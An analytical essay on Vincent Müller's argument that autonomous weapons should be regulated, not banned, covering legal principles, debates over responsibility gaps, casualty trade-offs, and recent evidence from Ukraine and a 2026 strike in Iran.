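# Vincent Müller's "Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News" and the case against a ban

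## What Müller's chapter argues and what it was answering

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. They differ from most armed drones, whose remote human operators decide on every attack. Human rights organisations began to campaign for a ban in 2012, and most academics who wrote about the question took their side. Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher then at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, disagreed in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He argued that states should regulate these weapons rather than ban them, because they would probably make war less terrible and would not let anyone escape responsibility for wrongful killings.

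Müller's chapter came out in 2016 in Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's *Drones and responsibility*, a collection on remote-controlled weapons, but he drafted it in 2014, at first with the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson as co-author. Simpson had served as a Royal Marines officer in Iraq, Afghanistan and Northern Ireland, and Müller had been a conscientious objector to German national service. They presented an early version of the argument, Simpson and Müller (2014), *Autonomous killer robots are probably good news*, at a conference on robots and philosophy in Aarhus that August. In November they condensed it into a policy memo, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014), which still listed the forthcoming chapter as joint work. The published chapter names only Müller as author. In his opening note, he thanks Simpson and refers readers to the memo for the policy detail and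 to Simpson and Müller (2015), *Just War and Robots' Killings*, for the philosophy of responsibility.

In their 2014 abstract, Müller and his co-author wrote that autonomous weapons would probably make wars "a bit less bad". Two years later, Müller wrote of reducing human suffering overall. He also added that autonomous weapons do not support extrajudicial killings, a point missing from the earlier abstract.

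### Which weapons he means

Müller defines an autonomous killer robot as one that selects and attacks targets without an operator's intervention after a human gives the initial command to attack. Ships have carried radar-guided guns that fit this definition since the 1970s. Current versions of the American Phalanx identify and fire on incoming missiles, rockets, artillery fire, aircraft and surface vessels according to criteria that the operator sets beforehand. Tanks have similar protection, such as the Russian Drozd and Arena systems and a German system that reacts in under 400 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, and speed is the main reason these systems have no "human in the loop".

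He also lists the Taranis, a British prototype of a jet-powered combat drone, as having a higher degree of autonomy. It can search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but may attack them only with permission from mission command. His last example, still imaginary in 2014, is a drone, perhaps with the size and appearance of a bird, that is ordered to find a particular person (by phone signal, say), pursue them and kill them, "rather like a 'hit man'". Müller expected that within a few years some states would be able to send such a drone anywhere in the world.

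So the class runs from a gun that shoots down missiles to a mechanical assassin, and not everyone drew its boundaries in the same place. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used almost the same definition, but in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) held that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, and he listed the Phalanx only among systems that have some. He distinguished autonomous machines, which can work in open and unpredictable surroundings, from automatic ones, which need a structured setting. After meeting with 21 states and 13 independent experts in March 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2014) reported that no internationally agreed definition existed. At that year's UN talks, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI,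 France and the United States thought it premature to write one. Müller thinks the subject itself is vague, because autonomy comes in degrees and a thing is always autonomous with respect to something else. He counts this as a difficulty for anyone who has to draft a ban.

### The campaign for a ban

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity*, a report asking governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. It argued mainly that these machines would lack the human qualities that help restrain the killing of civilians, and that the law would deter future violations less if courts had trouble holding anyone accountable for the harm.

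Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Heyns welcomed this as a form of moratorium. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, described it as a general prohibition for five to ten years, with loopholes. Müller also calls it a moratorium, but one the United States could change at any time.

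The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, started in April 2013. On 30 May, Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes the debate that followed as the first among states in any international forum. Heyns warned of "mechanical slaughter" and wanted every state to declare a moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework.

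His report is more even-handed than that recommendation might suggest. Heyns grants that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, that they do not rape, and that a robot, unlike a frightened soldier, can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. He also writes that autonomous weapons could foreseeably comply with the law "under certain circumstances", which Müller quotes as an admission. But Heyns does not think this settles the matter. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the weapons, and he also worries that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine determine whom to kill, even if machines save lives on average. If it is wrong, he thinks, no other consideration can justify using the weapons.

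The European Parliament adopted its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* on 27 February 2014, by 534 votes to 49 with 10 abstentions. The resolution is mostly about drone strikes outside declared wars, but its list of demands includes a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The first demand on the list is a ban on extrajudicial targeted killings.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. They met informally in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with record attendance according to UN Geneva (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) noted that the meeting produced no formal outcome, only a four-page summary from the French chair. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous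 weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that the delegates came closest to agreement on the idea that people should keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to target and attack. Müller describes these talks as the parties to the "Geneva Convention" discussing a ban, but the CCW is a different treaty, and its members were still forming their views in May 2014.

### Distinction and proportionality

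Much of the dispute is about two rules in the laws of war, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law).

Distinction is the duty to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. How hard this is for a machine depends heavily on the target. Müller thinks engineers could fairly readily build a weapon that recognises tanks or submarines, but that telling individual combatants from non-combatants is "likely to be very difficult for some time". Heyns says a robot would struggle to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and would also have to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

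Proportionality applies when the target is legitimate but civilians are nearby. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage sought, so it can permit an attack that will kill some of them. An army may be able to justify some risk to the house across the road when it destroys a large ammunition depot, but not flattening an apartment block to hit one parked lorry. The attacker has to make this judgement beforehand, without a formula. Heyns points out that lawyers fall back on notions such as good faith and the "reasonable military commander", and that a target's value changes from one moment of a conflict to the next.

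Müller answers that the robot need not make the judgement, because a commander can make it in advance when deciding where and when the weapon may operate. Commanders already do this with the Phalanx, which they set to "weapons free" only when it is nearly certain that fast, missile-like objects are hostile. Similarly, a commander could assign a future armed drone to a stretch of ocean that, on good evidence, contains only the enemy's navy.

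### The argument, step by step

Müller ends the chapter with numbered conclusions. Five of them make up the argument:

1. Autonomous weapons pose no substantial challenge to the laws of war.
2. They pose no substantial problem of responsibility.
3. Given both of these, the crucial question is whether their overall consequences are good.
4. Their overall consequences are probably good.
5. Therefore states should not ban them.

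Müller deals with the objections based on law and responsibility before he considers whether autonomous weapons would save lives, because an objection of principle could rule out the weapons however much good they did.

Müller starts his legal argument from the fact that any weapon that cannot comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality is already illegal, and that using one in war is a war crime. He sees no reason in principle why a robot could not comply. If a particular robot fails to, that is a reason not to use that robot. It would be a reason to ban the whole class only if autonomy made illegal killings difficult or impossible to prosecute. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when such a weapon kills wrongly. Müller replies that societies already live with rare cases of this kind in engineering and medicine, and that a robot's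 digital records would make them rarer in war.

The remaining question is about consequences. Müller weighs how much less bad wars would become against how much more likely they would become, and writes that if the weapons reduced human well-being, "we should not allow them". He accepts that states could stop these weapons, as they have banned anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons, so he does not defend them as inevitable. In the companion article, Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion without the chapter's appeal to overall consequences. They defend autonomous weapons within just war theory, on which adding up the benefits to many people does not by itself justify wronging one.

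Müller concludes without hedging that states should not ban killer robots, but he deliberately hedges his claims about law, responsibility and consequences. "Substantial" in the claims about law and responsibility leaves room for lesser problems, and "probably" qualifies both the title and the claim about consequences. Müller calls these hedges caveats and derives his policy recommendations from them, including binding technical standards and a clear chain of command. He also says that long-run utility is "very hard to say", and he considers the weapons good news only if they do not substantially raise the probability of war.

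Müller begins by conceding that killing and war are a great evil, and that more weapons are generally bad because they make killing more probable and usually waste resources. He also says he is "deeply concerned" about the use of drones for extrajudicial killings.

Müller denies that this last worry counts against autonomous weapons, especially his own bird-sized assassin. When a state kills a suspected terrorist in another country, lawyers ask whether a war is going on there and whether that country or the UN Security Council consented. The answers are the same whether the state used a rifle, a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. So Müller thought it "unfortunate" that the UN's report on autonomous weapons came from Heyns, its rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, during the dispute over drone strikes. Heyns connected the two subjects because he expected states to want autonomous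 weapons for targeted killing, since they could strike precisely anywhere in the world, even without a communication link. That prediction about use is compatible with Müller's point about legality. Müller himself says that remote-controlled weapons already threaten the line between war and peace, and that autonomous ones will continue the threat.

The five steps mix fact and value in different proportions. Whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians is an empirical matter. How reliably it must do so is not entirely empirical, and in their Blavatnik School of Government memo Müller and Simpson call it partly a moral and political judgement. The step about responsibility is mainly moral, because it has to settle whether an army may use a weapon that will occasionally kill wrongly with nobody to blame, though how often that would happen is a question of fact. The claim that only consequences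 remain once the objections from law and responsibility have been answered is entirely moral. It depends on there being no other objection of principle, and Heyns's worry about machines determining whom to kill is not among the four arguments that Müller sets out to answer. The claim that the consequences are probably good is almost entirely a forecast about casualties and how often states go to war. To get from that forecast to "do not ban", Müller also needs the moral premise, which he does not number, that states should not prohibit a weapon that breaks no principle and probably does more good than harm.

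## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Müller's claim that autonomous weapons pose no substantial problem of responsibility is mainly a reply to Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine acted with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error. Perhaps it judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

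Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The designers may have warned the buyer that the machine could pick wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices its designers could not predict or control. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine which targets the machine would choose. The machine can be responsible only if punishing it makes sense, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer. If engineers built a machine whose suffering mattered morally, armies would gain nothing by sending it to die in place of soldiers.

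The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious wrong and no person can rightly be held responsible for it. Sparrow holds that nobody can fight a just war with such a weapon, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds the practical reason that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals.

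Müller rules out any weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible. He does not demand a culprit for every death, because accidents happen in war, and he calls them regrettable but inevitable.

### Floods, drugs and the tolerance level

Müller replies that people already live with technologies that sometimes kill without anyone being responsible. Suppose an eight-metre flood brings down a bridge and kills people, on a river that has not risen above five metres in 200 years. The engineers could have built the bridge to survive, but doing that for every bridge would waste resources, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. Similarly, regulators license drugs knowing that a few patients will suffer serious side effects, because patients as a group are better off with the drug and each can expect to benefit when they take it.

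In both cases somebody has decided how reliable the thing needs to be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. A bridge's tolerance level might specify a temperature range, a lifespan of 100 years and a maximum load of five tons. Whoever sets the level has to weigh the cost of building the system against its value and the expected harm from its failures, and consider who would suffer from them.

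Once there is a tolerance level, it is fairly clear whom to blame for a failure. If a bridge built to carry five tons collapses, the driver is at fault if the lorry weighed seven tons, and the builder is at fault, probably along with the inspector, if the concrete contained too much sand. For weapons, public authorities would have to set the required reliability in attacking only legitimate targets, manufacturers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep to the conditions for which the weapon was licensed. Some killings would still happen even though all of them had done their duty, and Müller calls these accidents.

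Müller also accepts that responsibility gaps are undesirable, and that a weapon that produced them "systematically or even just frequently" should be ruled out. So he and Sparrow nearly agree on the principle. They disagree about how often such gaps would occur, and about whether a wrongful killing by a robot resembles a bridge collapse at all, since Sparrow stipulated that the aircraft in his example did not malfunction.

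### Child soldiers, and responsibility without blame

Simpson and Müller have a separate answer for machines that come close to making their own decisions. It starts from Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller agree that such gaps in responsibility exist in civilian life. When two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed the toddler James Bulger in 1993, nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the children's killings. They argue that giving a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and that negligent people are responsible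 for the outcome. Officers and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous robot would be responsible for the same reason.

The child-soldier argument seems right for bad robots, but it is less clear that it helps with good ones. Arming a child is wrong even before the child shoots anybody, and Kony's responsibility follows from that. Simpson and Müller also mention learner drivers, who become responsible for their own driving once they pass a test. A robot that passes its tests does not become responsible for anything, and the commander who then launches it is no longer negligent. So the argument does not establish who is responsible when a well-tested weapon, the kind Müller most wants to defend, kills wrongly.

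Simpson and Müller distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. Their example is Mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some people hallucinate. The company that sells it knows this, so it is responsible for the hallucinations and may owe compensation. But if the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000 and the drug stays below it, nobody can blame the company, because it has done everything it was morally required to do. They write that it might likewise be permissible to use a robot that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Those deaths would infringe the victims' rights, but nobody would be to blame for them.

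Judging whether a drug is performing acceptably requires figures for everyone who took it, because one patient's hallucination is not enough evidence. A weapon with an accepted error rate would need the same kind of figures, and the armed forces using it would hold them.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley objects that Simpson and Müller discuss machines that are too simple, such as ones that tell armoured vehicles from cars, when Sparrow was worried about machines that choose. This overlooks their child-soldier argument, which they meant for machines of that kind. Cogley's more interesting objection is that a group's good average record does not settle whether one of its members deserves punishment. If a soldier commits a war crime, we still have to ask whether he deserves punishment, even if better training has made his battalion safer for civilians than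 any earlier troops. Cogley thinks the same would hold for a sufficiently autonomous robot, and argues that such a robot could itself deserve blame. A sceptic about that last claim could reply that the robot, unlike the soldier, is not a moral agent and so cannot deserve blame.

### A fair distribution of risk

A further question is whether morality permits any error rate at all, and Simpson and Müller present a strong case that it does not. Suppose country B sends robots to fight in country A. B's soldiers are now safe, while A's civilians face a new danger they never agreed to. This is like the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads had cars and everyone else had to walk. In that world, they say, someone is to blame whenever a pedestrian is run over, usually a Toad.

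Their answer is a test with two conditions. Let r1 be the risk to A's civilians of being unjustly killed by an all-human force, and r2 their risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. First, r2 must be lower than r1. Second, r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that fails either condition is impermissible, even if it would save many of B's soldiers.

Simpson and Müller argue that saving the most lives overall is not the standard. To show why, they borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Lenman compared policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

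| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Who is worse off than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | – |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | Nobody |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | 1 million people |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | Nobody |
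| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | Nobody |

F leads to nine fewer deaths than E, but it does so by exposing a million people to five times their original risk for the sake of everyone else. Lenman holds that people who impose a risk must take reasonable precautions for each person affected, and must be able to justify the policy by that person's own reasons. Nobody in that million has a reason of their own to accept F.

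G is unequal too, but the less fortunate half still have their risk halved and do exactly as well as under E. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons would be like G, with B's soldiers in the group that faces no risk and A's civilians in the other. H would be fairer, since it shares the same ten deaths equally, but they say no option like H is available in war. Rejecting G because it is unequal would mean keeping some people in danger merely because others cannot also be made safer.

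Given the numbers, this is convincing. Simpson and Müller leave open whether r2 would in fact be lower than r1. But the comparison with G has other difficulties.

One problem is that A's civilians are not all alike. A weapon could lower their average risk while raising it for people whom its software tends to mistake for fighters, such as a farmer who carries long metal tools. That would be F again, within the group that was supposed to benefit. By Lenman's standard, r2 has to be lower than r1 for each civilian, or at least for each recognisable kind of civilian, which is much harder to establish than a lower average risk.

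Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam, which might collapse but still leaves the villagers below it safer from floods. Nobody causes the floods, but in war the original danger is that the deploying state's own human soldiers will kill unjustly, so that state would be taking credit for reducing a danger it creates. The reduction still benefits the enemy's civilians if the state is entitled to fight, but if it is the aggressor, those civilians can fairly say that the right comparison is with no attack at all.

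The dam and drug cases also differ from war on consent. The villagers' own council builds the dam, and patients can usually refuse a drug. Enemy civilians have no such say, and the regulator who decides how many mistakes are acceptable works for the government attacking them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that these civilians have not consented, but argue that they would have reason to accept the lower risk. That may justify using the weapon, but it gives the civilians neither influence over the regulator nor the compensation that the drug company might owe its patients. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that under American law the armed forces are immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries. Contractors are also largely immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications.

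### Can anyone convict the commander?

Human Rights Watch is mainly concerned with criminal law. It concedes that a commander who launched a robot intending it to kill civilians could be convicted, and that the state that used the weapon could be held responsible relatively easily. It worries about killings the commander did not intend. Commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot cannot have the necessary intent. Even if courts waived that requirement, prosecutors would have to show that the commander knew or had reason to know that the robot would kill unlawfully, and could have stopped it. A weapon that acts faster than people can react makes both hard to prove. Human Rights Watch adds that compensation without proof of fault would not replace criminal liability, since it neither condemns nor deters anyone.

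These points undermine any suggestion that the existing rules already cover the problem. They don't refute Müller's moral argument, because a person can be responsible for a death even if no existing court could punish them for it. Müller would also change the law to make it a war crime to make or distribute weapons below the required standard.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to close the moral gap by looking at what the commander controls. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and it bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake. Although the commander did not control whether those particular soldiers died, he did control whether anyone in the region was exposed to the risk, since without the order there would have been no bombing. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer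 is plainly responsible even though he cannot choose the victim. A mountain rescue leader whose risky attempt leads to a ranger's death must also answer for the decision, even if it was reasonable and nobody should blame the leader.

Himmelreich's argument is a good reply to the claim that the commander has no relevant control, and it fits well with Simpson and Müller's idea of responsibility without blame. It also shows that this kind of responsibility may require little more of the commander than explaining the decision and perhaps apologising. Human Rights Watch wants someone a court can punish, and Himmelreich does not claim to provide that.

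How much this matters depends on what punishment is for. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish wrongdoers, will not find a robot a satisfying target, and may turn on a scapegoat such as a programmer. Cogley doubts Danaher's account of the psychology. In a 2012 experiment, a robot that was judging a game insisted, incorrectly, that participants had not found enough objects to win. 65% of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. But being annoyed with a robot over a game is quite different from wanting it punished for a massacre, so Danaher's worry still stands.

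Other philosophers disagree about which part of Sparrow's argument fails. Lode Lauwaert (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility*, disputes his case both for the responsibility gap and for the principle that such a gap makes a weapon impermissible. Huzeyfe Demirtas, in a 2023 dissertation, accepts that nobody is responsible for what AI does but denies that this counts against using it. Isaac Taylor considered whether groups could be responsible where individuals are not, and concluded that this would help only to a limited extent. Nathan Wood (2024) replied that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. Taylor answered in *Responsibility for What?*, and the title is a fair question to put to Wood, because Sparrow and Himmelreich were arguing about whether anyone is responsible for each death,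 which is harder to establish than responsibility for deploying the weapon.

More recent work mostly supports Wood's view. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), Wood argues that people can use autonomous systems as extensions of their will and so keep control and responsibility. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Seumas Miller also holds that those who deploy unpredictable weapons are morally responsible for the results, and treats gaps in law and regulation as a separate matter. Miller still wants to prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision, so one can reject Sparrow's argument without accepting Müller's conclusion.

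### Would digital records narrow the gap?

Müller thinks the responsibility gap is tolerable and that autonomous weapons would make it smaller than it is now. In many wartime killings, nobody can establish what happened, whereas a robot can store a full record of its actions and the instructions it received. Such records would help convict the guilty. He expects them to prevent wrongful killings too, because there is "plenty of evidence" that police officers who film themselves commit far fewer crimes.

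He cites no study, but the best-known evidence at the time came from Rialto, a small city in California. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned 988 police shifts over a year to have cameras or not. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. The difference is large, but it is based on 25 incidents, and the same officers worked both kinds of shift.

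A much larger trial in Washington, DC, did not find the effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, compared 1,189 officers randomly assigned cameras with 1,035 assigned none. The differences in recorded use of force and civilian complaints were small and not statistically significant. So Müller's claim about police officers was too confident, at least as a general rule. It was also an odd basis for a claim about robots. A camera may restrain an officer who fears being caught, but a robot has no such fear, so the record could deter only the people who program and launch it.

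The records' value as evidence does not depend on the police trials. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that audit trails from military AI could supply evidence against commanders, so more automation would mean more accountability. This is plausible if investigators have access to the trails.

The war in Iran gives some reason to doubt that they will. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours after the US-Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven supports targeting and is not an autonomous weapon. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human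 makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Sparrow anticipated this kind of case when he asked whether a pilot is still responsible for destroying a target if the decision relied crucially on wrong information from an AI. At Minab, the question of responsibility applies to several people. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that targeting mistakes usually come from chains of human and machine error, so accountability must cover the whole system. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) likewise reduces the responsibility gap to older puzzles about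 collective action, including the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

An investigator would need good records to sort out those contributions. But by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outsiders cannot use whatever data the military holds to decide between the officials' account and Palantir's.

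Remote-controlled and AI-assisted weapons have the same problem, so Minab is no reason to think that autonomous ones would be worse, but it does count against Müller's claim that they would be better. Human Rights Watch had already noted that prosecuting a commander typically requires the state's cooperation and its internal military evidence. Bartlomiej Chomanski, summarizing a 2023 article for Adam Mickiewicz University, complains that philosophers have paid too little attention to how real militaries assign responsibility and to the incentives of the commanders who do it. An army that doesn't want to know who was at fault can leave even a perfect recording unexamined. Müller recommends that armies collect the data, but his chapter does not say who else should be allowed to see it.

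## Whether autonomous weapons would make war less deadly or more frequent

After discussing law and responsibility, Müller considers whether autonomous weapons would make wars less terrible or more common. He lists brief reasons to expect various effects but gives no measurements of their size.

Müller argues that robots would reduce suffering in war, partly because they do not rape, get angry or afraid, or intentionally commit war crimes "unless programmed to do so". They also follow orders more closely than human soldiers. He quotes Joseph Dyer, a former American vice admiral then at the robot maker iRobot, who said that armed robots "can fire second", an advantage that Heyns also grants. Drones also collect data that could help convict war criminals. Müller expects fewer deaths, injuries and traumas among soldiers and civilians, and so less damage to future generations.

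He sees two ways wars could get worse. Robots have limited judgement and common sense, so they will make errors and carry out illegal orders. Commanders may also kill more readily when they can pass the command to a machine.

Müller's reasons to expect more wars are mostly political. Leaders who expect to lose few soldiers face less resistance at home, especially to military action short of war. Commanders can decide more easily to carry out a particular strike. A strong state can keep up a low-level war against a weak enemy for longer. And if autonomous weapons make wars less terrible, governments will choose war more often.

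Müller can't use the claim that fewer civilians would die as a reason, because it is what he has to show. Obedience counts both for and against the weapons, because a robot that always follows orders will carry out a massacre that some soldiers would refuse to commit. The last reason for expecting more wars is the most awkward for him, since it means that the more the weapons reduce suffering, the more wars they may encourage.

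### How much more war would cancel the benefit

Müller says the outcome depends on how these effects balance, but he doesn't say how large either would have to be. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Müller's own, makes the trade-off clearer:

expected harm = probability of war × harm if war happens

If autonomous weapons cut the harm of a war by a fraction c and raise the probability of war by a fraction x, expected harm falls only when (1 + x)(1 − c) < 1, that is, when x < c/(1 − c).

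| Cut in the harm of each war | Rise in the probability of war that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

For example, 100 wars that kill 10,000 people each cause a million deaths, as do 125 wars that kill 8,000 each. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes the same objection, that a rise in the number of conflicts can outweigh lower casualties in each one.

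The formula is crude because it treats all wars as the same size, although a weapon might cause many skirmishes and prevent a few large wars, or the reverse. It also treats every additional war as a loss, even though an intervention that stopped a genocide would save lives. Simpson and Müller call the worry about a lower threshold for war "serious", but refer readers to Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu for opposing considerations. Beauchamp and Savulescu think states are often too reluctant to risk their soldiers to stop atrocities abroad, and that remote-controlled forces could make them more willing to intervene.

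### Compared with what?

A bigger problem is that Müller compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers when he discusses their benefits, but with remote-controlled weapons when he discusses the risk of more wars. Unlike soldiers, autonomous weapons don't feel rage or fear, or commit rape. But he points out that remote-controlled weapons also create the danger of more wars, and says that the difference between them and autonomous ones "currently looks minimal". Switching the comparison makes the benefit look large and the risk look small.

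Remote-controlled weapons already provide most of the benefits. An armed drone cannot rape anyone, and it can record its missions. Its operator has no reason to fear for their own life and can wait for the enemy to fire first. In the Blavatnik School of Government memo, Müller and Simpson admit that remotely operated weapons "achieve the same reduction of risk" for soldiers. They add that these weapons comply with the law exactly as well as people do, because people make the decisions, but that it is uncertain how well autonomous weapons would comply.

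Invented numbers show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose that, compared with an all-human force, remote-controlled weapons cut the harm of each war by 15% and make war 20% more likely, while autonomous weapons cut the harm by 20% and make war 26% more likely.

| Comparison | Harm of each war | Probability of war | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons against human soldiers | −20% | +26% | +1% |
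| Autonomous against remote-controlled weapons | −6% | +5% | −1% |
| Harm against human soldiers, probability against remote-controlled weapons | −20% | +5% | −16% |

Either consistent comparison comes out close to zero. Only the mixed one, which resembles Müller's, makes autonomous weapons look like very good news.

Müller can reply that remote control is not always possible. The memo would permit autonomous killing only for a compelling military reason, and it gives three: the fighting is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the communication link may fail. These reasons explain why an army would fight better with autonomous weapons, but they don't by themselves show that fewer people would die. Still, if an army whose drones have lost their signal would otherwise shell the area, a drone that can finish the attack alone might well be better for the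 civilians nearby. The right comparison is with whatever the army would have used instead, which varies by attack.

### Arkin, Sharkey and the choice of targets

Much of the expected benefit to civilians depends on whether machines can apply distinction and proportionality. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known optimist, expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes kill out of revenge, fear or frustration. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and block illegal ones. In Simpson and Müller's terms, he thinks r2, the risk to civilians with autonomous weapons, would probably be lower than r1, the risk without them.

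The computer scientist Noel Sharkey disagrees. An ethical governor can apply its rules only to what the weapon's sensors detect, and Sharkey doubts that any machine can reliably recognise a civilian. The law is little help to a programmer, because it defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Sharkey also separates two problems of proportionality. Software can help choose the bomb that will do the least damage to the houses around a target, but deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths is much harder, and he thinks a human has to do it.

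Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" which side is right. The answer probably depends on the target. Their examples are mostly easy cases, such as aircraft, submarines, and tanks in nearly uninhabited country. They thought it feasible that within a decade weapons would accurately distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles by heat and shape.

But the advantages Arkin sees in robots matter most at checkpoints and in villages, because soldiers who panic or lose their temper endanger civilians mainly when they are among them. Those are also the places where a robot would have the most trouble distinguishing fighters from civilians. A weapon that hunts submarines has few civilians nearby to mistake for targets, but it replaces sailors who had little opportunity to commit atrocities. So Müller can't simply add the moral advantages of robots in close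 combat to their technical reliability at sea.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Drones now dominate the war in Ukraine, accounting for over 95% of strikes according to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But this figure does not show how many strikes used autonomous weapons. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that the technology in use was "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or guiding the drone in the last part of its flight. A drone is not an autonomous weapon in Müller's sense if a person has picked the target and the software only steers towards it.

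This limited autonomy makes a large military difference. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, because they no longer depend on a skilled operator and a radio link that the enemy can jam. The range of target recognition has also increased, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and the software can identify some decoys and camouflaged targets that fool people. These improvements make Simpson and Müller's forecast about recognising military vehicles look reasonable.

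However, a failure in the CSIS figures means that a drone didn't engage its target, so the figures don't measure how often drones killed the wrong person. CSIS also describes the precision of the strikes as "not very high", since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a reasonable radius and not on a specific point. That may be good enough against a position in an empty field, but in a town the same radius could include people's homes.

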